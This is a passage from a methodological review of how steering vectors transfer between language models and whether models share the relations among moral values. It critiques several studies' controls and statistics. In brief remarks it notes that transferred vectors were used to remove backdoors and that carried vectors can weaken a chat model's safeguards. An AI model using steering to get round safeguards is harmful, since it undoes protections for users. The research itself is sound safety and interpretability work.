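The cosine between the carried vector and the receiver's own vector would have been a misleading measure of transfer, whether it was low or high. The sentiment vectors carried into Gemma had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own vector, yet they had 72% and 70% of its steering effect. Gemma's mean difference barely separates the two classes of review (AUROC 0.63), so most of its length probably has nothing to do with sentiment. When mean differences computed from shuffled labels were carried across, the 95th percentile of the cosine reached 0.66 in the worst case, so a cosine of 0.6 can be weak evidence of transfer.

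### Transfer within a family

Transfer ought to be easiest between models from one family, which have the most in common.

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, transferred steering vectors from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B. For base models, they fitted an affine map on ten million tokens of general text, far more than Sadeghi and Becker used. They tested the map on multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour, such as whether it would agree that secrecy helps it reach its goals. For each question, they recorded how strongly the 9B model preferred one answer over the other, first with its own steering vector and then with the transferred one. The two sets of preferences correlated highly on most tasks, and the squared differences were small.

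This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because both runs use the same questions and the same model, which strongly prefers some answers even without steering. At a steering strength of zero the correlation is exactly 1, and it would stay high for any vector that had very little effect. Subtracting the unsteered preference from each score and correlating the changes would be more informative.

Bello and colleagues also add the map's constant term to the transferred vector, using $\mathbf{F}\boldsymbol{\delta}+\mathbf{f}$ where the derivation above gives $\mathbf{F}\boldsymbol{\delta}$. If $\mathbf{f}$ is perpendicular to $\mathbf{F}\boldsymbol{\delta}$ and three times as long, the sum has a cosine of only 0.32 with $\mathbf{F}\boldsymbol{\delta}$, and the vectors for different behaviours all point in roughly the same direction. The size of $\mathbf{f}$ in their maps would determine how much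 this matters.

Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fitted a linear map between models without running any text through them. They found the map that best converts 100,000 of one model's unembedding vectors, which a model uses to score each possible next token, into those of another. They then applied this map to steering vectors from the middle layers. This can work because a vector added to the residual stream persists to the end, where the model compares the stream with the unembedding vectors.

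Lee and colleagues transferred steering vectors for seven behaviours, including corrigibility (accepting changes to one's goals), sycophancy and a preference for immediate rewards, from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to the 8B model. In most cases, the 8B model's likelihood of choosing the relevant answer changed with steering strength much as it did under its own vector. Among four sizes of GPT-2, subtracting a toxicity vector transferred from another size usually reduced toxic text about as much as subtracting the model's own. They present these results as curves and bars without a summary number, so we can't say what share of the effect survived the transfer.

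The map was fitted without any contrast text, so it can't have learned the labels. But it is well suited to transferring a preference for certain words. The tokens nearest to the transferred vector for immediate rewards include "simpler" and "immediate", and those nearest to the toxicity vectors are largely insults and swear words. GPT-2 models could share a direction for swearing without sharing any representation of insults as harmful. Lee and colleagues also found that the embeddings of the Gemma 2 models align poorly, so this method might fail on the pair for which Bello and colleagues report success with activations.

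Chen and colleagues' language vectors, described in the previous section, either transferred well or hardly at all between the same two Gemma models. Evidently, a vector may not transfer even between models in the same family.

### Transfer across families

In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the chat versions of Llama2-7B, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B. They tested the seven behaviours that Lee and colleagues tested, plus four other concepts: fairness, harmfulness, happiness and fear. They fitted each map by ordinary least squares, once on the texts that define the concept and once on the texts for a different concept.

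Corrigibility gives the clearest positive result. Without steering, Llama2 gave the corrigible answer a probability of 64%, and its own vector raised this to 91%. Vectors transferred from the other two models, using maps fitted on another concept's texts, raised it to 74% and 84%. In Llama3.1, the transferred vectors raised the probability from 82% to between 89% and 91%, about as much as the model's own vector did.

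Other results varied more. By a count of the published tables, the transferred vector did worse than no steering in 10 of 108 comparisons when the map was fitted on the concept's own texts, and in 22 of 108 when it was fitted on another concept's texts. The paper's prose gives 4 and 17 failures out of 216, which doesn't match the tables. Transfer between the two Llama models wasn't consistently better than transfer between Llama and Qwen. With maps fitted on another concept's texts, happiness transferred better between Llama and Qwen, while fear transferred better between the two Llama models.

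In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) tested whether learned mappings can transfer steering vectors in models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The vectors were for two safety tasks, refusing harmful prompts and removing backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a trigger in the prompt). They report that the transfer succeeded and that small models can help to align larger ones. According to Bello and colleagues, the mappings are mainly nonlinear autoencoders trained on the same data as the steering vectors, and the affine versions gave mixed or negative results. A nonlinear map trained on the steering data could learn to produce a useful vector by itself, so these results are better evidence that the method is practical than that the models share a representation.

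Some of these studies also found that carried vectors can weaken a chat model's safeguards.

Murphy and Brostow's persona vectors kept 57% of their effect on average, which is in the middle of Sadeghi and Becker's range for steering. Both studies fitted their maps on material unrelated to the labels and compared the result with the receiving model's own vector, so they are the better guide to what survives transfer between model families. The small forum study tested one pair of models within the Llama family and one pair across families, and its toxicity probe transferred less well across families. None of these experiments transfers a vector for Care or any other moral foundation, and the concepts they do transfer, such as truthfulness, sentiment and character traits, are only related to such values.

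### What can look like transfer

A map fitted on texts about a concept can make two models' vectors for that concept match whether or not the models represent it similarly, as the section on Procrustes alignment showed. Huang and colleagues' two sets of maps give an idea of how much this matters. On a scale from 0 to 10, transferred happiness vectors raised the rated happiness of replies by an average of 3.4 points with maps fitted on happiness texts, but by 1.3 points with maps fitted on another concept. For fear, the gain fell from 3.8 points to 0.4.

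Fitting the map on another concept's texts does not fully solve the problem either. The texts for all seven behaviours are two-option questions, so a map fitted on one behaviour is also fitted to the format of the others. This may be why changing the fitting texts left multiple-choice failures at 4 of 42 comparisons but raised failures in free-form replies from 6 to 16 of 42. The control is to fit the map on general text that excludes both the contrast set and its format, and to transfer a vector computed from shuffled labels through the same map.

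Adding a large enough vector in any direction can also change a model's behaviour. When Huang and colleagues tested random maps on the multiple-choice questions, the answer probabilities moved towards 50%, as expected from random choice. On questions about cooperating with other AIs, unsteered Qwen2 gave the relevant answer a probability of 9%. Its own vector raised this to 11%, while vectors sent through random maps raised it to about 50%. Judged only by the size of the increase, the randomly mapped vectors would look far more effective. The corrigibility result is more convincing partly because those probabilities started above 50% and moved further away from it.

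The remedy is to compare against a random direction that has the same side effect. Sadeghi and Becker did this in an experiment on factual questions. Their "unknown" direction separates questions that a model never answered correctly in six attempts from those it answered correctly at least once. Steering along it makes the model say "I don't know" more often. They measured this effect on uncertain errors, which are wrong answers that the model rarely repeated when asked again. The table gives the increase in "I don't know" answers in percentage points. Its last column subtracts the random direction's effect from the effects of both the carried direction and the model's own direction before taking their ratio, a correction that Sadeghi and Becker don't make.

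| Source and receiver | Carried vector | Receiver's own | Random direction | Share kept | Share kept beyond random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA to Qwen | 12.0 | 30.1 | 9 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Gemma to Qwen | 23.9 | 30.1 | 9 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Qwen to LLaMA | 13.2 | 44.4 | 7 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Gemma to LLaMA | 14.4 | 44.4 | 7 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| LLaMA to Gemma | 10.4 | 18.3 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Qwen to Gemma | 7.3 | 18.3 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

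LLaMA's vector seemed to keep 40% of its effect in Qwen, but most of that is what a random push of the same size would have done. Gemma's vector, by contrast, clearly carried something into Qwen. (The carried probes for this concept kept 89 to 96% of the above-chance AUROC, so reading again transferred better than steering.)

Refusal is easy to mistake for moral judgement. A transferred vector that makes a chat model decline more requests may have affected only refusal, which Zhao and colleagues found to be separable from harmfulness. Some benchmarks also include "refusal" questions that have nothing to do with harm. One that Lee and colleagues reproduce asks whether there is a God, and the refusing answer is that the model has no personal beliefs. The precautions from the section on choosing texts apply here too: computing the harm vector from answered requests only, and asking the receiving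 model about harm instead of counting its refusals. As a check, a transferred refusal vector should leave the receiving model's answers about harm mostly unchanged.

A scoring method can make a vector seem to transfer when it hasn't, particularly if the method counts words. Huang and colleagues scored fairness by the share of replies containing gendered terms such as "women", treating fewer as fairer. Llama2's own fairness vector lowered that share from 98% to 56%, while a vector from Qwen2, carried by a map fitted on a different concept, lowered it to 20%. The transferred vector may simply have stopped Llama2 from mentioning women. That seems much more likely than a mismatched map making Llama2 fairer than its own vector did. In Qwen2 itself, the model's own fairness vector raised the share from 44% to 50%. A better test would give the receiving model pairs of cases that differ only in the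 person's gender, such as two otherwise identical loan applications, and measure how differently it treats them. Researchers should also score replies steered by a random vector in the same way, and check that the steered text still makes sense.

### What can hide it

Testing a steering vector at the wrong layer can make a shared concept seem absent. In Sadeghi and Becker's layer sweep, LLaMA's own truthfulness vector widened the gap between true and false answers by 0.455 at layer 10, 0.333 at layer 14 and 0.011 at layer 28. In Gemma the effect fell from 0.561 to 0.046 between layers 21 and 27. Each layer had its own side-effect budget, so these figures are only roughly comparable. The probes' AUROC was still 0.937 at LLaMA's layer 28, and in Gemma it fell only from 0.968 to 0.964. A researcher who chose layers by probe accuracy could therefore pick one where no truthfulness vector works,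 whether it comes from the same model or another. The best layer also depends on the concept. Qwen's sentiment vector kept getting stronger towards the end of the network, while its truthfulness vector peaked in the middle.

The researcher should therefore steer the receiver with its own vector first and test transfer only at layers where that works. This determines the receiver's layer but not which source layer to pair with it. Sadeghi and Becker paired layers by relative depth. Bello and colleagues did the same, but for one of their tasks they first searched for layers where steering worked in each model. Chen and colleagues chose the pair with the highest SVCCA score. These studies differ in too many other ways for a comparison of their results to show which method is best.

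A researcher could measure the effect of layer matching by keeping the receiver's layer and the contrast set fixed, fitting a new map from each of several source layers, and comparing the transferred vectors at the same level of side effects. If the researcher reports only the best source layer, the control with shuffled labels needs the same search over layers. Bello and colleagues suggest avoiding the choice of layer by mapping from all the source model's layers together, but such a map has many more weights to fit.

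Testing at only one steering strength can also hide a successful transfer, because too little has no measurable effect and too much produces nonsense. Huang and colleagues used a fixed strength for the seven behaviours and chose it by hand for the other four concepts. Lee and colleagues used a factor of 20 for three sizes of GPT-2 and 4 for the largest. Tuning by hand avoids some failures but can give the transferred vector more chances to succeed than the vectors it is compared with. Testing every vector at the same series of strengths, and comparing them at the same level of side effects, deals with both problems.

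A weak map is harder to rule out. Suppose a Care vector consists of equal parts Care and an irrelevant difference in tone, and the two models represent both identically. If the map keeps 80% of the tone but only 30% of Care, perhaps because the texts used to fit it rarely vary in Care, the transferred vector is mostly tone. Rescaled to its original length, it contains half as much Care as the original vector. If only the Care part affects behaviour, steering will be half as strong, and someone looking only at that result would wrongly conclude that the models only partly agree.

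Sadeghi and Becker guarded against this by calling a concept unshared only if the map fitted its texts at least 80% as well as it fitted neutral text. The highest figure for any pair was 67%, for sentiment from LLaMA to Gemma, so their experiment could not show that two models differ on a concept.

The matched non-moral concepts suggested earlier as baselines can also help show whether a loss of steering effect comes from the models or the map, if the researcher carries them through the same map and it fits their texts about as well as the Care texts. If tense, for example, keeps 80% of its steering effect and Care keeps 40%, the models probably differ on Care. If both keep 40%, the map is the more likely cause, and the next step is to fit it on more text, including stories in which people help and hurt one another.

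## Comparing the relations among several values

A weak map between two models can make a shared concept look unshared, and the transfer experiments could not rule this out. Without using a map, researchers can check whether Care relates to Fairness, Loyalty and other values in the same way inside Llama and Qwen. They can compare the angles between value vectors within each model, because those angles don't depend on the other model's coordinates.

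### From vectors to tables

For each of $m$ values, the researcher computes a direction $\mathbf{v}_i$ in the first model, such as a mean difference or the weights of a probe, and tabulates the cosines:

$$C_{ij} = \frac{\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}_j}{\|\mathbf{v}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{v}_j\|}$$

The same texts give a second table, $C'_{ij}$, for the other model. Each table has $m(m-1)/2$ distinct entries off the diagonal, which is 10 for five values and 190 for twenty. The score is the correlation between the two lists of entries, usually Spearman's $\rho$, which compares only the entries' ranks.

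Rotating a model's activations leaves its table unchanged, and the two models can have different widths. Stretching the activations does change the table, so outlier coordinates are still a problem. If every vector has a large component along the same coordinate, all the cosines will be high.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* notes that this is a form of representational similarity analysis. The usual version has one row per text, but here each row represents a whole value, so differences in topic between individual texts largely average out.

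The correlation between two models' cosines does not depend on the average size of the cosines in each model. If the pairwise cosines among three values are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in one model and 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in another, the correlation is perfect, even though the values' directions are much closer together in the second model. The average cosine is therefore worth reporting too.

### Two theories of how human values relate

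Moral Foundations Theory sorts its five foundations into two groups. Care and Fairness are "individualizing" because they protect individuals, while Loyalty, Authority and Sanctity are "binding" because they hold groups together. A model that followed the theory would have higher cosines within these groups than between them. Yu and colleagues point out that the grouping is not stable across cultures even in human questionnaire data, so a model that lacks it may still resemble people.

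Schwartz's theory of basic human values arranges values around a circle. Neighbours such as benevolence and universalism support each other, and values on opposite sides, such as self-direction and conformity, conflict. If 20 values are spaced evenly, the theory predicts that the cosine between two values $k$ steps apart is $\cos(18^\circ \times k)$.

Comparing each model with a theory doesn't establish how similar the models are to each other. If two models' tables each have a linear correlation of 0.5 with the theory's table, the correlation between the models' tables can be anything from −0.5 to 1. It is 0.25 if the parts that the theory doesn't explain are uncorrelated. Two models can also match each other perfectly while both contradict the theory.

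### How the baseline creates angles

Some cosines come from the subtraction that produces the vectors. Suppose the average activations of five classes of moral text and one class of baseline text are vectors $\boldsymbol{\mu}_1,\dots,\boldsymbol{\mu}_5$ and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_0$, all of length $r$ and all at right angles, so that no class is related to any other. If the researcher subtracts the same baseline from each moral class, then

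$$\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}_j = (\boldsymbol{\mu}_i-\boldsymbol{\mu}_0)\cdot(\boldsymbol{\mu}_j-\boldsymbol{\mu}_0) = r^2, \qquad \|\mathbf{v}_i\|^2 = 2r^2$$

and every cosine is 0.5. If the researcher instead contrasts each of the $m$ classes with the average of the others, every cosine is $-1/(m-1)$, or −0.25 for five classes. These figures would appear in every model, whatever the classes were about.

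A table in which all the cosines are equal has no pattern to correlate. But classes usually lie at different distances from the rest. If class $i$ has length $r_i$ and the baseline has length $b$, the cosine is

$$C_{ij} = \frac{b^2}{\sqrt{(r_i^2+b^2)(r_j^2+b^2)}}$$

Suppose the Sanctity texts have unusual vocabulary about bodies and food, so that their average lies three times as far out as the others. Sanctity then has a cosine of 0.22 with each of the other foundations, which still have cosines of 0.5 among themselves. The same texts could produce this pattern in any model, and two models' tables of cosines would then correlate perfectly even though none of the classes are related.

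| Contrast | Cosine between unrelated classes |
|---|---|
| Each class minus its own separate baseline | 0 |
| All classes minus one shared baseline | 0.5 |
| The same, with one class three times as far out | 0.22 with that class, 0.5 among the rest |
| Each of five classes minus the average of the other four | −0.25 |
| Each of twenty classes minus the average of all twenty | −0.05 |

Small samples have a similar effect. Averages of random texts differ from one another only by sampling error, and with enough effective dimensions these errors are about equally large and nearly perpendicular. Subtracting the same baseline average from each would therefore give even meaningless categories vectors with cosines of about 0.5 with one another.

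With separate baselines, sampling error lowers the cosines. If the split-half method gives two vectors reliabilities of $R_i$ and $R_j$, the expected cosine is roughly the true one multiplied by $\sqrt{R_iR_j}$. A value whose texts are unusually varied has a less reliable vector, so it looks isolated in every model. Dividing the measured cosine by $\sqrt{R_iR_j}$ corrects for this.

Giving each value its own matched baseline texts avoids most of these problems. If that isn't possible, the researcher can run the same calculation on non-moral categories with the shared baseline and check whether the resulting table differs from the moral one.

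### What a handful of values can show

The ten cosines among five values are not independent, because each value contributes to four of them, so the ordinary $p$-value for a correlation is wrong. The Mantel test deals with this by repeatedly relabelling the values in one table, moving rows and columns together, and recomputing the correlation each time.

Five values have only 120 relabelings, including the true labeling, so $p$ can't go below 1/120, or about 0.008. The design described earlier compares twelve cross-family pairs of models and requires $p$ of about 0.004 or less for each, so no pair could pass with five values, even if its tables matched exactly. Six values have 720 relabelings, which lowers the limit to about 0.0014.

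The smallest possible $p$ is higher when the tables have simple patterns. If Sanctity stands apart in both tables and the other four foundations are interchangeable, 24 of the 120 relabelings leave the table unchanged, so $p$ can't go below 1/5. A test of the theory's grouping can't give a $p$ below 0.10, because there are only ten ways to divide five foundations into a pair and a trio.

Pooling several models increases the number of possible relabelings, although studying more values is the better solution. A researcher can average the correlation over all pairs of models and relabel the values in each model separately. Four models with five values allow $120^3$ distinct combinations, about 1.7 million. This tests whether the models share any arrangement, but it doesn't identify which pairs share it.

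### Do models follow the human theories?

Yu and colleagues first tested whether each foundation can be distinguished from mere convention. They projected Reddit posts onto the foundation's vector and measured the difference between the two groups' mean scores, in units of the spread within the groups. All 35 combinations of seven base models and five foundations showed a significant difference, from 0.16 to 0.71. These differences are modest, since two normal distributions that differ by 0.16 overlap by more than 90%, and each comes from the model's best layer.

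They then measured the gap between every pair of foundations in all 14 models. Loyalty and Authority were close together in every model, with gaps of 0.06 to 0.27. Sanctity was isolated in 12 models, and Fairness was closer to Authority than to Care in 12. The foundations therefore form roughly three groups (Care alone, Sanctity alone, and Fairness with Loyalty and Authority), which differ from the groups the theory predicts.

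Yu and colleagues suggest that pretraining and later tuning both reward compliance, which would bring Fairness, Loyalty and Authority closer together. But Fairness is also nearer to Authority than to Care in six of the seven base models, so tuning isn't necessary for that closeness. The theory's Fairness category may also be too broad. A revised version divides it into Equality and Proportionality (people getting what they deserve), and some researchers count Proportionality as binding. If the Fairness vignettes are mostly about cheating, their closeness to Authority is less surprising.

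A poor vector could also explain why Loyalty and Authority nearly merge. The Loyalty vignettes are much more positive in tone than the Authority ones, so a vector computed from their difference partly measures sentiment. If the Reddit posts don't differ in sentiment, this vector would separate them badly even if the model represents the two foundations quite differently.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, from August 2026, also compared models with Moral Foundations Theory and again found no sign of the predicted groups. It used three base models from one developer, Ai2: OLMo-2 with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and OLMoE, which activates only some of its weights for each token. Its six foundation probes, including one for liberty, separated moral sentences from matched neutral ones. The probes' directions were related but far from identical at every layer. A shared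 baseline can't easily explain why the directions were related, because the same procedure produced nearly unrelated directions for the non-moral concepts mentioned earlier.

The most consistent pairing was Care with Sanctity, which the theory puts in different groups. But the study had little chance of confirming the theory. Six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so $p$ couldn't go below 0.10. Each probe was also trained on just 32 pairs of sentences for 2,048 coordinates, and the resulting noise could hide a real grouping.

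The study also trained probes on 15 kinds of dilemma, each a conflict between two foundations. Probes for two dilemmas that shared a foundation had an average cosine similarity of 0.273, compared with 0.196 for those that didn't ($p = 0.0001$). Fifteen dilemmas give 105 pairs to compare, so combining a few values allows a much more powerful test than comparing the values alone.

In this study Sanctity pairs with Care, while in Yu and colleagues' models it is separate from nearly every other value. The two studies use different models, texts and measures, and any of these could explain the discrepancy. Running both sets of texts through both sets of models would help show which does.

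Schwartz's circle has more support. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) built about 26,000 examples covering 20 values, each with a question, an answer that expresses the value and a neutral answer. They computed a steering vector for each value, subtracted the average of all 20 vectors, and correlated the cosines between the resulting vectors with the circle's predictions. The subtraction removes most of the shared-baseline effect, along with anything all the values really have in common. Like the two studies above, this one tested each model against a theory.

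In the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, the ordinary mean-difference method gave a Spearman correlation of 0.46 with the circle. The best method, which builds vectors from sparse autoencoder features, gave 0.51. In the instruction-tuned version, the correlations fell to 0.24 and 0.33.

The reported $p$-value for the best result, below $10^{-13}$, follows from treating the 190 pairs of values as independent, which can be misleading. Suppose a model only divides the 20 values into two opposite groups of ten, with a cosine of 1 within groups and −1 between them. If the groups happen to be two halves of the circle, the linear correlation with the theory is 0.55, higher than the 0.51 that the best method reached on the same measure. Of the 184,756 ways to choose ten values out of twenty, only the 20 that form half a circle reach 0.51, so a random division would do so about once in 9,000 times.

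That is still unlikely to be due to chance. But the correlation alone doesn't show that the values form a circle, because one broad division, perhaps between values centred on oneself and values centred on others, could also produce it. The researchers could check this by computing the correlation using only pairs of values from the same half. If the values do form a circle in the model, neighbouring values within each half should still have higher cosines than distant ones.

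Shared texts could also contribute, because most of the examples come from a collection of arguments that annotators could label with several values at once. If an argument counts towards both benevolence and universalism, it makes their vectors more alike in any model, and related values are the most likely to be labelled together. Abootorabi and colleagues rightly include a check that uses only texts with a single label.

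### Do models agree with one another?

Yu and colleagues didn't correlate the tables, but the patterns they counted are evidence of agreement between models. Twelve of the 14 models agree, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the 14 include base and tuned versions of the same model and several sizes from one developer. If each family counts only once, Sanctity is isolated in three of the four, with Qwen3 the partial exception. If each family isolated one foundation at random, at least three of the four would isolate the same one about 14% of the time. The strength of the evidence lies somewhere between what these two ways of counting suggest.

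The rough grouping of the foundations recurs across model families, but how strongly a model separates each foundation varied much more. In Qwen2.5-7B the separation grew steadily with depth, while in the 14B and 32B versions it changed sign repeatedly in the middle layers. Instruction tuning also affected families differently, as the earlier comparison of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B showed. It increased the separation of Sanctity in Mistral-7B by 0.25, while in Llama-3.1-70B no foundation changed by more than 0.14.

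*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, October 2026) offers the most direct comparison. It uses 66 values from the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. These range from refusing to help concentrate power illegitimately to leaving out unnecessary padding, and many concern good assistance more than morality. For each value, a model answered questions under instructions to follow the value and under instructions to oppose it, and the value's persona vector was computed from the two sets of replies.

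Liu and colleagues computed these vectors in two Olmo-3 and two Qwen-3 models, both as pretrained and after fine-tuning on instructions selected to be neutral about the 66 values. They correlated the tables of cosines for all 28 pairs of these eight versions and found an average Spearman correlation of 0.84. Averaging the published figures separately gives 0.83 between families and 0.86 within them, so agreement is almost as high between families as within them. Correlations between the two families' pretrained versions were 0.82 to 0.86, so developers' later safety tuning can't be the main cause of the agreement.

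With 2,145 pairs of values, chance is very unlikely to explain the correlation either. But one broad contrast could again produce much of it. If some vectors mostly separate good assistants from bad ones and others separate caution from directness, the tables will match wherever the models share that division. Subtracting the average vector, as Abootorabi and colleagues did, would remove the part common to all the values. Computing the correlation only over pairs of values of the same kind would test the finer structure.

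Another result suggests that the finer structure is less stable. For 266 values observed in conversations with Claude, the tables of an Olmo model and a Qwen model correlated at 0.82. But when Liu and colleagues sorted the values into groups within each model, the two groupings had an adjusted Rand index of only 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match. The two results are compatible because small differences in cosine can move a value from one group to another. Still, a list of value categories derived from one model may not fit another.

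### Do the angles predict behaviour?

Yu and colleagues steered each model with each foundation's vector and measured its answers to a moral questionnaire. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers changed in nearly a straight line with steering strength ($R^2 \geq 0.90$) and in the intended direction. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a small enough push in any direction changes a network's output almost linearly, and the researchers searched all layers for one that met the criterion. A random direction would also have the right sign at some layers, so the count needs to be compared with the count for random directions.

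A more informative experiment tests relations between values from different theories. Yu and colleagues steered models along the vector from Authority to Care and gave them a questionnaire based on Schwartz's values. This steering should raise scores for universalism and benevolence and lower scores for tradition and conformity. Across 14 models, these four scores and two broader ones moved as predicted in 64 of 84 cases. The cases amount to fewer than 84 independent tests because the broader scores average several values and the six outcomes therefore overlap. Self-reported political views moved as predicted in only 4 of the 14 models.

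Steering can work without this geometry. Abootorabi and colleagues also tested vectors optimised directly to change the output. These steered about as well as the vectors computed from activation differences, but their correlations with Schwartz's circle in Qwen3.5-9B were only between −0.06 and 0.12. Vectors that followed the circle more closely had more predictable side effects, strengthening compatible values and weakening opposed ones. Because the geometry depends on how the vectors are computed, a researcher comparing models should use the same method in each.

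Liu and colleagues used the cosines to predict the effects of training. They trained copies of each model on one value at a time, for 49 of the values, and measured how much behaviour changed on all 66. The cosine between two persona vectors correlated at 0.45 with the effect of training on one value and testing on the other. The similarity of the values' written descriptions correlated with that effect at only 0.05. The cosine is the same in both directions but training effects may not be, so the highest possible correlation was about 0.89. The table of cosines therefore partly predicts how values affect one another.

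The training effects also agreed between models but depended heavily on the training method. The tables of effects correlated at 0.87 to 0.94 when the method was the same, even across model families, and at 0.58 to 0.69 when the methods differed, even for the same model. Each method had its own training examples, which were the same for every model. So the choice of method and texts affected the relations among values more than the choice of model did, at least in this experiment.

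### Moral structure, language statistics or the choice of texts?

Researchers interpret this kind of agreement differently. Yu and colleagues see separable foundations as support for moral pluralism, the view that morality has several irreducible parts, and argue that such a structure can emerge from language alone. Liu and colleagues describe their correlations as initial evidence of a value space shared across models. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* attributes the arrangement it found to the statistics of the training corpus. A sceptic could go further and say that any competent model would tell the texts apart, because a language model wrote them to fit categories supplied by the theory.

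The first two views differ less than they seem to. A language model can learn how care relates to fairness only from regularities in text, so the structure could depend on corpus statistics and still be moral. It is more useful to ask whether the relations reflect more than which words occur together.

To test that, a researcher can build a third table from the same texts with simple word vectors, or with an outside model that only embeds sentences. If $A$ and $B$ are the two models' tables and $T$ is the table from the texts, the partial correlation is

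$$r_{AB\cdot T} = \frac{r_{AB}-r_{AT}\,r_{BT}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AT}^2)(1-r_{BT}^2)}}$$

Suppose the models' tables correlate at 0.84. The correction lowers this to 0.69 if each table correlates at 0.7 with the text table, and to 0.16 if each correlates at 0.9 with it. Liu and colleagues already embedded the models' replies in this way to predict training effects, so they could make the calculation without new data. If the correction removed all the correlation, the result would be hard to interpret, because a good sentence embedding captures moral meaning as well as vocabulary. Simple word counts are a cleaner control for vocabulary. Murphy and Brostow's correction for co-occurrence removed little of the similarity between models for words in general, but the result could differ for moral relations.

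Sentiment doesn't explain Yu and colleagues' grouping in any simple way. Loyalty and Authority are the closest pair, even though their vignettes differ more in average sentiment than those of any other pair. Sentiment could still explain what the moral directions share in the OLMo models. Adding non-moral categories with strong emotional content, such as illness, bereavement and good news, would help test this. If Care is as close to bereavement as it is to Fairness, the models may share a representation of distress.

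The effect of the chosen texts is the easiest to test and may be the largest. In Liu and colleagues' study, one language model wrote the instructions for following and opposing each value, and all the models received them. Two values with similarly worded instructions could produce similar replies, and therefore similar vectors, in every model. Researchers can avoid this by having different people write two independent sets of texts for the same values, then computing the first model's table from one set and the second model's from the other. The correlation between the tables that a single model produces from the two sets is the realistic maximum for the correlation between models. If that maximum is 0.9 and the models still correlate at 0.8, the wording explains little of their agreement. If it is only 0.5, the table depends so much on the wording that a high correlation between models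 on shared texts is weak evidence about the values.

Changing the moral theory as well would test whether the result depends on the categories. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* mentions a rival account, morality-as-cooperation, which divides morality into seven domains. Seven domains can be relabeled in 5,040 ways, so the $p$-value can be as low as 0.0002. A researcher could also run the test on seven non-moral categories, such as kinds of work or weather. If the relations among those match just as closely across two models, the models may well share the relations among moral values, but only as part of a general similarity in how they relate words and situations.
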